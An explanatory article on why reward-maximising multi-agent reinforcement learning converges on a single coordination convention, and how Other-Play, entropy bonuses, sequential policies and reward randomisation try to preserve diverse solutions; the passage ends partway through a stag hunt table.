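# Why reward-maximising multi-agent reinforcement learning settles on a single strategy, and how diversity objectives try to prevent it

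## What it means for a team to settle on one strategy

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In cooperative tasks, such as running a simulated kitchen with two cooks or playing a cooperative card game, every agent receives the same reward. These tasks often have many equally good solutions. Training only to maximise reward usually ends with one of them, and the resulting agents often do badly with a partner who learned another. Since about 2019, researchers have tried several remedies, many of which add a term to the training objective that favours strategies unlike those already found.

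### The task and the training

The usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$. Each agent $i$ receives a private observation $o_t^i$, which may show only part of that state, and chooses an action $a_t^i$. Together, the actions move the environment to a new state and produce a single reward $r_t$ shared by all agents. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish.

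An agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation:

$$\pi_\theta(a^i \mid o^i)$$

Here the rule is a neural network and $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters. The return is the total reward collected over one episode. Averaged over many episodes it becomes the quantity that training tries to raise:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

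The discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later rewards count for a little less.

Policy gradient methods shift the parameters in the direction that raises $J$. The most common estimate of that direction, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, give it, is

$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big]$$

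The advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better an action turned out than the policy's average result from the same situation. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. The formula has no term for solutions the policy has stopped trying or for what other training runs have found.

Repeating this update many times on the same batch of experience can change a policy so much that it breaks. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, takes away the incentive for large changes. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the updated policy gives to the action taken at step $t$, divided by the probability it had before the update. PPO maximises

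$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big]$$

With $\epsilon=0.2$, a policy gets no further credit in a round for making a good action more than 20 per cent likelier than it was before. Schulman and colleagues tested this clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

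The multi-agent form, MAPPO, averages the same clipped term over all $n$ agents and a batch of $B$ samples. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, write it as

$$\frac{1}{Bn}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i^{(k)}A_i^{(k)},\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i^{(k)},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i^{(k)}\big)+\sigma S\big(\pi_\theta(o_i^{(k)})\big)\Big]$$

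The last term is an entropy bonus, where $S$ measures how random the policy is and $\sigma$ sets the bonus's weight. The advantages come from a second network, the critic, which predicts the return. MAPPO's critic is centralised, and all the agents share it, as *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains. The critic can take in the whole state of the environment because it is used only during training; afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. Agents with the same kinds of observations and actions usually share one policy network as well.

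MAPPO performs well by the usual measure. In the two-player version of the card game Hanabi, where 25 is a perfect score, Yu and colleagues reached an average of 23.89 with teams whose members had learned together.

### Four landmarks

Suppose two agents must meet at one of four equally good landmarks. Each picks a landmark without seeing the other's choice, and the team earns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. One training run ends with both agents going to the northern landmark. A second run differs only in its random seed, the number that fixes the network's starting weights and the chance events of training. It ends with both agents going to the eastern landmark, so the teams from both runs earn the maximum reward of 1.

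Training or testing a team whose members learned together is self-play. Testing agents from separate training runs with each other is cross-play. For two teams $A$ and $B$, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, average the two possible mixed pairs:

$$\tfrac12\big[J(\pi_A^1,\pi_B^2)+J(\pi_B^1,\pi_A^2)\big]$$

In a task from *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), agents choose among four valid landmarks. If each run picks its landmark at random, agents from two runs meet one time in four, and the average cross-play return is 0.25. In the paper's fuller version of the task, the self-play baseline earned 0.00 with its worst unfamiliar partner in each of five runs.

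Going north is a convention, an arbitrary choice among equally good ways to coordinate that works only if the partner makes the matching choice. Conventions can also be signals. Ni and colleagues describe a small game in which one agent sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and the other must guess the number. Every pair trained in self-play develops a private code. The consequences of a mismatch depend on the task and can be severe. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine robots that avoid collisions by swerving left or right. Robots from separate self-play runs would crash half the time.

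Zero-shot coordination is the problem of cooperating with a partner never met in training, without further learning. An easy way to test for it is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs of the same algorithm. If these agents cannot cooperate with each other, there is little reason to expect either to cooperate with a person.

### Two senses of collapse

"Collapse" here means ending with one solution when several good ones exist. In within-run collapse, a single training run ends with one solution, as when a team always goes north. The formal reason for this involves agents choosing independently, and is clearest in games with two actions. In across-run collapse, repeated runs all end with the same solution.

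In the landmark example, let $p_k$ be the share of runs that settle on landmark $k$. The average cross-play return is then $\sum_k p_k^2$. If each landmark is equally likely, this is 0.25, and it takes about eight runs on average to find all four solutions, so repeating training is a partial remedy. Now suppose the northern landmark is slightly closer to the start and every run ends there. Cross-play is perfect, but more runs won't find the other three solutions, and a person who walks south will wait there alone. A good cross-play score therefore doesn't show that a set of policies is diverse, and may mean that they all learned the same solution.

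Diversity between whole solutions, the subject here, also differs from diversity between teammates. In a kitchen, one cook may fetch onions while the other plates soup. Those are different roles within one solution, and a team that divides the work this way in every episode has still settled on one strategy. In the landmarks example, both members of a team behave alike, while one team's solution differs from another's. A diversity measure, meaning a number for how different two policies are, can compare either teammates or whole teams. A high value for teammates does not show how many solutions training has found.

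### Self-play agents meet people

The problem became obvious when researchers paired such agents with humans. For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, plate it and deliver it for a shared 20 points. The researchers trained some agents with PPO in self-play and others by population-based training, where several agents learn together and altered copies of the best replace the worst. They also recorded people playing with each other, fitted a model to imitate them, and trained another PPO agent with that model as its partner.

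Sixty people, recruited online, then played five kitchen layouts, each person with one type of agent. The agent trained on human data earned more than the other two in three layouts and roughly matched the better of them in the remaining two. Across all five layouts, its advantage was statistically significant but smaller than with simulated humans.

In the games, Carroll and colleagues saw habits that resemble the landmark problem. In a layout with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. A person would start filling the bottom pot while the agent waited for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents' strategy relied on traffic running clockwise for some parts of the job and anticlockwise for others, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

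Some of this happens because a partner who moves a little differently creates situations the agent has never seen, and a network can behave senselessly in unfamiliar situations even when no convention is involved. Carroll and colleagues thought this was unlikely to be the main cause, but later work found that it explains a good deal. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten PPO agents per layout, had them play with each other, and stored situations from those games. They then started new self-play episodes from the stored situations. Different policies never trained together, so they had no chance to agree on a convention.

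| Layout | Self-play return | Cross-play return | Gap | Gap after training from stored situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in Overcooked come largely from poor coverage of situations. That explanation fits Forced Coordination well but fits Coordination Ring less well, the layout in which agents and people collided over which way round to walk. There, 60 per cent of the gap remains, although scores vary a lot between runs. Asymmetric Advantages has no gap at all, even though it is the kitchen with the neglected pot. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different implementations, but this is what across-run collapse would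 look like, with agents that work perfectly together but all lack the habit a human partner brings.

### Other-Play and its limits

One way to avoid clashing conventions is to stop agents from forming them. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) begins with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. Matching on any of nine levers earns them 1 point, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine 1-point levers, so agents from separate runs match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Two strangers who reasoned it through would both pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

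Other-Play reaches that answer by using the symmetries of the game, which are relabellings of its actions, states and observations that leave the rules unchanged. Swapping two of the 1-point levers is a symmetry. In place of the ordinary return, the algorithm maximises

$$J_{OP}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy under a randomly drawn relabelling. In practice each agent sees its own random relabelling in every training episode. A policy that always pulls the third lever then meets a partner spread over all nine equivalent levers and earns 0.11. The 0.9 lever stays put under every relabelling and earns 0.9.

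Hanabi has a symmetry of this kind, since its card colours are interchangeable. Players see each other's cards but not their own, so they rely on hints. The base learner scored 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. Adding Other-Play left self-play almost unchanged, at 23.93, and raised cross-play to 15.32. In a stronger variant that also learned to predict which cards were playable, Other-Play raised cross-play from 17.65 to 22.07. In a small trial, 20 members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their seed, so even a high cross-play score was a poor guide to performance with people.

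Other-Play needs a list of symmetries in advance. Listing them is easy for card colours, but finding them automatically in a large task may be infeasible. Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025), in *Expected Return Symmetries*, instead learn transformations that turn one high-scoring policy into another. Using these in Other-Play gave better zero-shot coordination than using the game's true symmetries. They also point out that agents can form needlessly specific conventions in a game with no symmetry at all. Even when the symmetries are known, Other-Play doesn't prevent every such convention. One of the Hanabi agents trained with it used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

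Other-Play does not always single out one policy either. Treutlein and colleagues give a two-round game with two levers, in which matching earns 1 and failing to match loses 1. Both agents choose at random in the first round and then see what the other did. If they matched, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. Each rule is optimal under Other-Play, with an expected total of 0.5, but an agent that repeats gets −0.5 when paired with one that switches. Training runs found both rules about equally often. A tie-breaking rule agreed in advance fixes this, but Treutlein and colleagues consider it unsatisfactory because strangers have no such arbitrary prior agreement. And if all the options are alike, as with the four landmarks, every policy scores 0.25 under Other-Play, so the objective does not favour any of them.

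A newer method uses a large entropy bonus and needs no list of symmetries. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in an idealised form of policy gradient training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which favours no option over its symmetric equivalents. In Hanabi, a larger bonus than usual gave better cross-play than all the earlier specialised methods. In Yokai, another test environment, a bonus large enough to make all runs agree produced an extremely poor policy. The method deliberately makes separate runs converge, which is useful only if the policy they converge on is good.

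### Two reasons to want several solutions

Other-Play and related methods search for one policy that independent learners would all choose. The methods described next collect many policies, for two separate reasons.

One reason to search for several strategies is to find a better one. Hu and colleagues note that self-play can stop at an inefficient equilibrium, where no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone, although the team could do better by changing together. Suppose one of the four landmarks gave a reward of 2. A team that had settled on a 1-point landmark would lose reward if only one member moved to the better landmark, so the team might never leave. A search that keeps producing different solutions $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ can get the team past this equilibrium. Only the best solution, with return $\max_k J(\pi_k)$, needs to be kept.

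The other reason is to prepare for unknown partners. Here the collected policies stay in use as a partner population, against which a further agent, the cooperator, trains to earn a high average return:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(\pi,\pi_k)$$

A best response to a single partner is the policy that earns the most reward with that partner, and the cooperator learns a best response to the group as a whole. Teiletche and colleagues give the usual argument for diversity, which is that a new partner is more likely to resemble one the cooperator has met if the population covers more strategies. If the cooperator can see its partner moving, it can learn to follow by practising with teams from all four landmarks, but not by practising with four copies of the northern team.

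A search for the highest return would discard mediocre solutions, but they may be essential for training a cooperator. If people tend to meet at a landmark with a reward of 0.9, the cooperator needs training partners who go there.

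## The XOR and permutation games: why one run ends with one solution

The smallest game with two equally good team solutions has two agents and two actions. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call it the XOR game, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each agent acts once, without seeing the other's choice. The team earns 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. So one agent should play action 1 and the other action 2, and it doesn't matter which does which. This is the landmark game with two landmarks and one agent's labels swapped.

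### Following the gradient

Let $p$ be the probability that the first agent plays action 1, and $q$ the probability that the second agent does. The expected return and its gradients are

$$J=p(1-q)+(1-p)q,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p}=1-2q,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q}=1-2p$$

Each agent's gradient depends only on what the other agent does. If the second agent plays action 1 less than half the time, the first agent gains by playing it more often. When both agents play each action half the time, independently of each other, both gradients are zero and the return is 0.5, but this equilibrium is unstable.

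Suppose the first agent starts at $p=0.55$ and the second at $q=0.5$. The first agent's gradient is 0, so $p$ doesn't change at first. The second agent's gradient is −0.1, so $q$ falls. Once $q$ is below 0.5, $p$ starts to rise, which makes $q$ fall faster. If the first agent starts at $p=0.45$ instead, $q$ rises and $p$ falls. In the table, each update moves a probability by a quarter of its gradient, and probabilities stop at 0 and 1.

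| Update | $p$ and $q$, starting from $p=0.55$ | $p$ and $q$, starting from $p=0.45$ | Return in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 and 0.500 | 0.450 and 0.500 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.628 and 0.375 | 0.372 and 0.625 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.785 and 0.216 | 0.215 and 0.784 | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.927 and 0.073 | 0.073 and 0.927 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1.00 |

The initial sign of $p-q$ determines the outcome. The gap between the two probabilities grows by 50% with each update, so a difference of 0.05 becomes a fixed division of labour within eight updates. Fu and colleagues prove that separate policies trained this way can reach an optimal solution, because randomness in the updates moves the agents off the balance point if they start there.

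This collapse happens only within each run. If the starting points are random, half the runs end with each solution, and agents from different runs earn 0.5 together on average. Repeated runs tend to agree only when far more starting points lead to one solution than to the other, as in the stag hunt.

### Why independent agents cannot keep both solutions

A team could play both solutions and still score 1 every time if both agents acted on the same coin toss before each episode. If the agents choose independently, using both solutions requires each of them to play action 1 some of the time, so they will sometimes both play it in the same episode and earn nothing. If each agent tosses its own fair coin, each of the four joint actions occurs a quarter of the time, and only two of them earn the reward. No independent policy with any randomness reaches a return of 1, so a training method that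 succeeds has to drop one of the solutions.

The same argument works for larger teams. In the permutation game, $n$ agents each choose one of $n$ actions and earn 1 only if all the choices differ, which can happen in $n!$ ways. Once the other agents have chosen different actions, only one action is left for the remaining agent, so an agent that varies its choice independently will sometimes clash. To earn the reward every time, each agent must therefore stick to a single action of its own.

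Fu and colleagues express this through entropy, a measure of how spread out a policy's choices are:

$$\mathcal H(\pi)=-\mathbb E\big[\log \pi(a^1,\dots,a^n)\big]$$

An optimal team of independent agents has entropy 0. If the agents choose one after another and each one sees the earlier choices, the entropy of an optimal team can be as high as $\log(n!)$. Such a policy is called sequential or auto-regressive. With the agents in order from 1 to $n$, it has the form

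$$\pi(a^1,\dots,a^n\mid o)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi^i\big(a^i\mid o^i,a^1,\dots,a^{i-1}\big)$$

With four agents, the first picks uniformly at random from the four actions, the second from the remaining three, the third from the remaining two, and the fourth takes the one left. Each of the 24 solutions then occurs with probability $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac1{24}$, and no two agents ever choose the same action.

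Fu and colleagues trained independent and sequential teams on the four-player game, in which 24 of the 256 possible joint actions earn the reward. Over 1,000 test episodes, the independent team they examined played the same rewarded joint action every time, while the sequential team played all 24. Entropies were nearly the same across three seeds.

### The Bridge game

We can learn little from a one-move game about whether a network can keep several solutions over a whole episode, so Fu and colleagues built Bridge, a small grid with a crossing wide enough for only one agent. The two agents start at opposite ends, and each has to reach the other's starting point, losing reward at every step in proportion to its distance from the goal. They cannot swap places, so one has to step aside while the other crosses, and either can wait.

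When the agents stood at the ends of the bridge, the independent policies had an entropy of 0.01, and the same agent always crossed first. The sequential policy's entropy was 0.74, slightly above the 0.69 of an even choice between two actions. Sometimes the first agent crossed and sometimes it stepped aside, and the other agent responded accordingly.

The comparison is not quite even, because the sequential policy was trained with an entropy bonus of weight 0.05 and the independent ones with 0.01. The larger bonus can't be the whole explanation, though, because the sequential policy's entropy fell to 0.02 when Fu and colleagues removed another technique, multi-step optimisation. This technique trains the first agent's choices alone, then the first two agents' choices together, and so on, always towards the full return. Removing the attention mechanism from the network lowered the average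 entropy only to 0.60, but the results then varied widely between seeds.

When agents choose in sequence, each must broadcast its action to the agents after it before the time step ends. This breaks the Dec-POMDP assumption that each agent acts only on its own observations. Broadcasting may be reasonable for robots on a common network, but an agent working with a person in a kitchen can't get the person's next move in advance. Fu and colleagues also report that these policies learn more slowly than independent ones, especially with many agents.

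In larger games, there is less evidence that one policy can contain several solutions. Fu and colleagues tried sequential policies in simulated football and in small battles from the video game StarCraft, and found it hard to see distinct strategies alternating. They did find new forms of coordination, such as two soldiers who took turns to fire so that the enemy kept turning from one to the other and reached neither. Those policies won nearly all their test games.

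### Shared networks and value decomposition

Sharing one network among agents, which is common in MAPPO, can keep them from reaching even one solution. Two XOR agents with the same policy and nothing in their observations to tell them apart have $p=q$, so their return is $2p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 0.5. Adding each agent's index to the network's input fixes this. In Bridge, Fu and colleagues measured a return of −0.64 for a shared policy without the index. With the index, the return was −0.48, the best possible, and agents with separate networks matched it.

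Value decomposition methods learn a score for each agent's own actions and combine the scores so that the best joint action always consists of each agent's top choice. These methods cannot represent the XOR rewards. If the first agent scores action 1 above action 2, the solution in which it plays action 2 can't count as best. If both agents score their two actions equally, all four joint actions get the same combined score. Such methods still found one XOR solution when they collected their own experience, but two of them, QMIX and QPLEX, averaged −1.18 and −1.48 in Bridge.

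### How a small lead grows

A policy that can represent every solution may still lose some of them in training, as the sequential policy did in Bridge without multi-step optimisation. Fu and colleagues do not analyse that failure, but a simple mechanism could produce it.

Consider a single policy that chooses among several options. An option could be a landmark, or a complete joint action chosen by a team acting in sequence. The network gives each option $k$ an adjustable number $z_k$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

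$$\pi_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad J=\sum_k \pi_k r_k,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k}=\pi_k(r_k-J)$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward for option $k$. The factor $\pi_k$ in the gradient is there because the policy learns about an option only when it tries it. Now take two options $a$ and $b$ that share the highest reward $r$. The logarithm of their odds is $z_a-z_b$, so under small gradient steps it changes at the rate

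$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_b}=(\pi_a-\pi_b)(r-J)$$

If the policy already favours $a$ and still earns less than $r$ on average, it comes to favour $a$ even more. This happens because the policy tries $a$ more often, so $a$ receives more of the credit for beating the average, even though it is no better than the other solutions.

Suppose the probabilities start at 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Then $J=0.5$, and the three logits change at rates 0.15, 0.10 and −0.25. The log-odds of $a$ over $b$ therefore grow at 0.05. Following the same equations further gives this path:

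| Return | $\pi_a$ | $\pi_b$ | $\pi_c$ | Odds of $a$ over $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 0.778 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 1.8 |
| 0.945 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.055 | 2.7 |
| 0.987 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.013 | 4.3 |
| 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 9.3 |

The probability of option $b$ rises at first because some probability shifts to it from the worthless option $c$. It later falls, even though $b$ earns exactly as much as $a$.

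Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prove more generally that when two best options are unequally likely, the odds favouring the likelier one strictly increase as long as some other option is worse. Their proof uses a quantity that stays fixed during training, $e^{-z_b}-e^{-z_a}$, which can also be used to fill in the table by hand. They leave open how far the odds rise, but in the example the probability of $a$ approaches 1. The gradients of the logits sum to zero, so the logits keep a constant total. As $c$'s logit falls without limit, another must rise without limit, and only $a$'s can do so while the quantity stays fixed. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, give the same winner-take-all limit for any number of correct options when one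 starts ahead.

However, the policy may approach this limit slowly. The factor $r-J$ shrinks as the policy improves, and by the last row of the table the push on the log-odds has fallen from 0.05 to under 0.002. A run that stopped there would still choose $b$ about one time in ten.

Sampling noise can push training towards one solution even when several start out equally likely. Real training uses a limited batch of attempts instead of the exact average, so two equally probable options come up unequally often in a batch. If the estimated advantages are slightly too high, the option that came up more often becomes more probable, and the next batch is sampled from the updated probabilities. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* with a policy that chose from a short list of outputs, three of them correct. When all the outputs started with the same probability,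 training still ended with one correct output, and which one it was depended on chance.

Once an option becomes rare, it has few chances to recover. An option with a probability of 0.01 appears in about 15 per cent of batches of 16 attempts. The other batches provide no direct evidence that it works.

### Objective or training method

The 2026 papers disagree about the cause of collapse. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same log-odds formula and conclude that collapse is built into the objective, whatever the algorithm. This goes too far for equally good options, where the objective allows collapse but doesn't favour it. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that when every correct answer earns 1, all mixes of correct answers have the same expected reward, so a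 policy that always picks $a$ scores no higher than one that divides its choices evenly.

Barzdukas and colleagues show that changing the update rule can change the outcome even when the objective stays the same. The natural gradient is a version of gradient ascent that measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, not the logits. This removes the factor $\pi_k$, so each logit changes at a rate set only by its reward. In the example, $a$ and $b$ would keep their odds of 1.5 and end at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4.

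Most experiments in these papers train language models on problems with several correct answers. D'Aliberti and colleagues built five sets of these problems, including graph colouring and arithmetic puzzles, with a checker that identifies which solution an answer uses. They measured the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions, $1-\sum_c q_c^2$, where $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$. When the solutions are landmarks, $\sum_c q_c^2$ is the average cross-play return. They compared three training methods on all five sets, using a model of about three billion parameters, and the probability of different solutions fell in 14 of the 15 cases.

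More sampling did not help much. In one set of runs the measure ended at 0.004, and using 50% more samples raised it only to 0.013 with longer training and 0.008 with larger batches. Storing one example of every solution found and training on them all equally raised it to 0.38, and the model also solved more problems. This fits the feedback account well, because a stored solution no longer has to turn up by chance before training can reinforce it.

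### What carries over to teams

The analyses leave out much of what happens in MAPPO. They ignore clipping, and they mostly give each option its own logit, whereas a network shares parameters across situations. They also cover a single choice with a reward at the end, whereas a kitchen episode contains hundreds of choices with rewards along the way. The feedback is a plausible reason for sequential teams to lose solutions, but the formula can't predict how fast they would lose them.

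Independent agents in the XOR game have a more basic reason to collapse to one solution, which is that they lose reward whenever they mix their actions. A single agent gets the same reward however it mixes its best options, so it collapses only because of how it trains. The natural gradient would preserve the single agent's mix, but it can't help the XOR agents, because their independent policies can't represent a mix of the two solutions.

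Remedies designed for a single policy can therefore backfire. Sinha and colleagues divide the reward for each outcome by how often that outcome occurs. In the three-option example, this changes the logits at rates 0.4, 0.6 and −1, so $b$ catches up, and the policy settles at 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The method worked well in their tests with language models and with the design of molecules. But apply it to two independent XOR agents, treating each joint action as an outcome, and the first agent's gradient becomes

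$$\frac1p-\frac1{1-p}$$

This pushes both $p$ and $q$ to 0.5, so the agents choose their actions at random and the team earns 0.5 on average. Practising stored examples of both XOR solutions equally often would also pull the agents towards random choice. Sinha and colleagues also note that their method doesn't apply directly to algorithms with a learned critic, such as PPO, which rules out MAPPO in its usual form.

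Dymetman analyses another common remedy, a penalty for moving away from the starting model, known as a KL penalty. This penalty singles out one mix of correct answers. As its weight shrinks towards zero, the ideal policy keeps the starting model's proportions among correct answers and drops the wrong ones. But if the network cannot represent that policy, a small penalty tends to favour a policy concentrated on very few answers. Independent XOR agents are an exact case of this. If they start from coin flips, the ideal policy is an even mix of the two solutions, which they can't represent.

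### What an entropy bonus adds

It may seem that a larger entropy bonus would keep both solutions alive. For independent agents, the bonus makes each agent's own choice more random without linking the choices. With a bonus of weight $\sigma$, the XOR agents maximise

$$J+\sigma\big[S(p)+S(q)\big]$$

where $S$ is the entropy of one agent's choice. At the weight of 0.01 that Fu and colleagues gave their independent policies, the best policy is still almost exactly one solution. At 0.4, the best policy has one agent playing action 1 about 86 per cent of the time and the other about 14 per cent. The team then plays its main solution in 73 per cent of episodes and clashes in 25 per cent. It plays the alternative solution in only 2 per cent, so most of the added randomness goes into mistakes. If the weight is 0.5 or more, coin flips become the only optimum and every run agrees on them, at a return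 of 0.5. This is a small version of what happened in Yokai, where a bonus large enough to make the seeds agree produced a very poor policy.

An entropy bonus works better for a policy that chooses whole solutions, because it leads to probabilities proportional to $e^{r_k/\sigma}$, which are equal for equally good solutions. In this simplest case, the bonus changes the objective so that an even mix is the best policy, although Sinha and colleagues write that entropy bonuses only oppose collapse and don't remove its cause.

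Lochab and colleagues warn that a bonus over all outputs can add probability to wrong ones. This problem grows with the number of wrong outputs. Suppose $\sigma=0.1$ and two correct outputs each have reward 1. With one wrong output, the optimal policy almost never chooses it, but with a million, it chooses a wrong one about 96 per cent of the time. Lochab and colleagues instead add a penalty that evens out the probabilities among correct answers only.

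Long tasks bring a further difficulty. An entropy bonus usually applies to each step rather than to the final solution, so a policy can vary its steps and still settle on one result. Sinha and colleagues trained a policy on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. The policy found both early in training, but even with an entropy bonus, it later ended nearly every episode at the destination with 35 routes.

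### Single-peaked policies in larger teams

When actions are continuous, such as how hard to turn a robot's joint, many algorithms are further restricted because they draw each agent's action from a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak. If good actions lie on both sides of a poor one, the distribution can sit on one side or spread over all of them, but it can't have a peak on each side.

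In *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Balim and Li (2026) built a task to show how a Gaussian policy limits exploration. An agent chooses a number. The reward falls as the number moves away from 0, except for narrow bumps near −0.5 and 0.5, where it is slightly higher than at 0. Actions near −0.5 also have a small chance, at most 0.5 per cent, of reaching a state with a very large reward. A policy that can take any shape develops a peak at each bump and eventually finds the large reward. The Gaussian policy stays centred on 0 and narrows with every update, so the agent tries actions near −0.5 less and less often.

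Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a single Gaussian agent has at most a 0.45 probability of ever reaching the valuable state. In the team version, all $n$ agents must succeed on the same attempt, and the bound becomes $0.45^n$, or about 20 per cent for two agents and 4 per cent for four. In their two-agent experiment, the Gaussian team's return stayed near zero throughout training, while the team with unrestricted policies came close to the best possible return.

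The task exaggerates the effect because its agents explore separately until they have all succeeded, so almost any individual chance of failure would compound as the team grew. The single peak matters because it makes that individual chance so high. Zhang and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a diffusion model, a network that produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value and can represent several peaks. This improved results on several standard multi-agent tasks. Each agent still draws its action independently, so a team can explore two solutions but would clash if it kept playing both.

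## The stag hunt: why repeated runs find the same solution, and randomised rewards as a remedy

In the XOR game, half of the starting points lead to each solution, so a few repeated runs usually find both. Repetition helps much less when nearly every starting point leads to the same solution. The starting points that lead to a solution form its basin of attraction. In the stag hunt, a classic game, one basin can be far larger than the other.

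Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare without seeing the other's choice. Catching the stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses the payoffs below, where $c$ is the loss of a hunter who hunts the stag alone.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
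|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | $a=4$ | $c$, for example −5 |
| Hunt hare | $b=3$ | $d=1$ |

Each hunter does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hare. They are not tied, since the first gives each hunter a reward of 4 and the second only 1. Repeated runs can still all miss the much better equilibrium, because training reaches it from only a small share of starting policies.

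### When hunting stag pays

If the partner hunts stag with probability $q$, hunting stag earns $qa+(1-q)c$ on average and hunting hare earns $qb+(1-q)d$. Stag pays more when

$$q>\frac{d-c}{(a-b)+(d-c)}$$

At $c=-5$ this threshold is 6/7, or about 86 per cent, because choosing stag instead of hare gains a hunter 1 point if the partner also chooses stag and loses 6 if the partner doesn't.

The same threshold governs training. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the two hunters' probabilities of choosing stag, and call the threshold $\tau$. The first hunter's gradient is

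$$\frac{\partial U_1}{\partial\theta_1}=\big[(a-b)+(d-c)\big](\theta_2-\tau)$$

where $U_1$ is that hunter's expected payoff. The second hunter's gradient has the same form, with $\theta_1$ in place of $\theta_2$. If both hunters start below the threshold, both probabilities fall and the run ends with hare. At least one hunter must start above it for the run to end with stag.

Tang and colleagues turn this into a bound. With $\varepsilon=(a-b)/(d-c)$, the threshold is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Their Theorem 1 covers starting probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with $\varepsilon$ below 1. The chance of reaching the better equilibrium is then at most

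$$1-\frac{1}{(1+\varepsilon)^2}=\frac{2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}{1+2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}$$

At $c=-5$, $\varepsilon$ is 1/6 and the bound is about 27 per cent. At $c=-100$ it is about 2 per cent.

The actual chance is even lower, because the bound also counts runs in which one hunter starts just above the threshold and the other far below. If training follows the gradient in small, exact steps, the two probabilities move closer together while their average moves away from $\tau$. The run ends with stag only if the average starts above $\tau$, which happens with probability $2(1-\tau)^2$ at these payoffs.

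| Lone stag hunter's payoff $c$ | Threshold $\tau$ | Upper bound from Theorem 1 | Chance with small, exact steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 27% | 4% |
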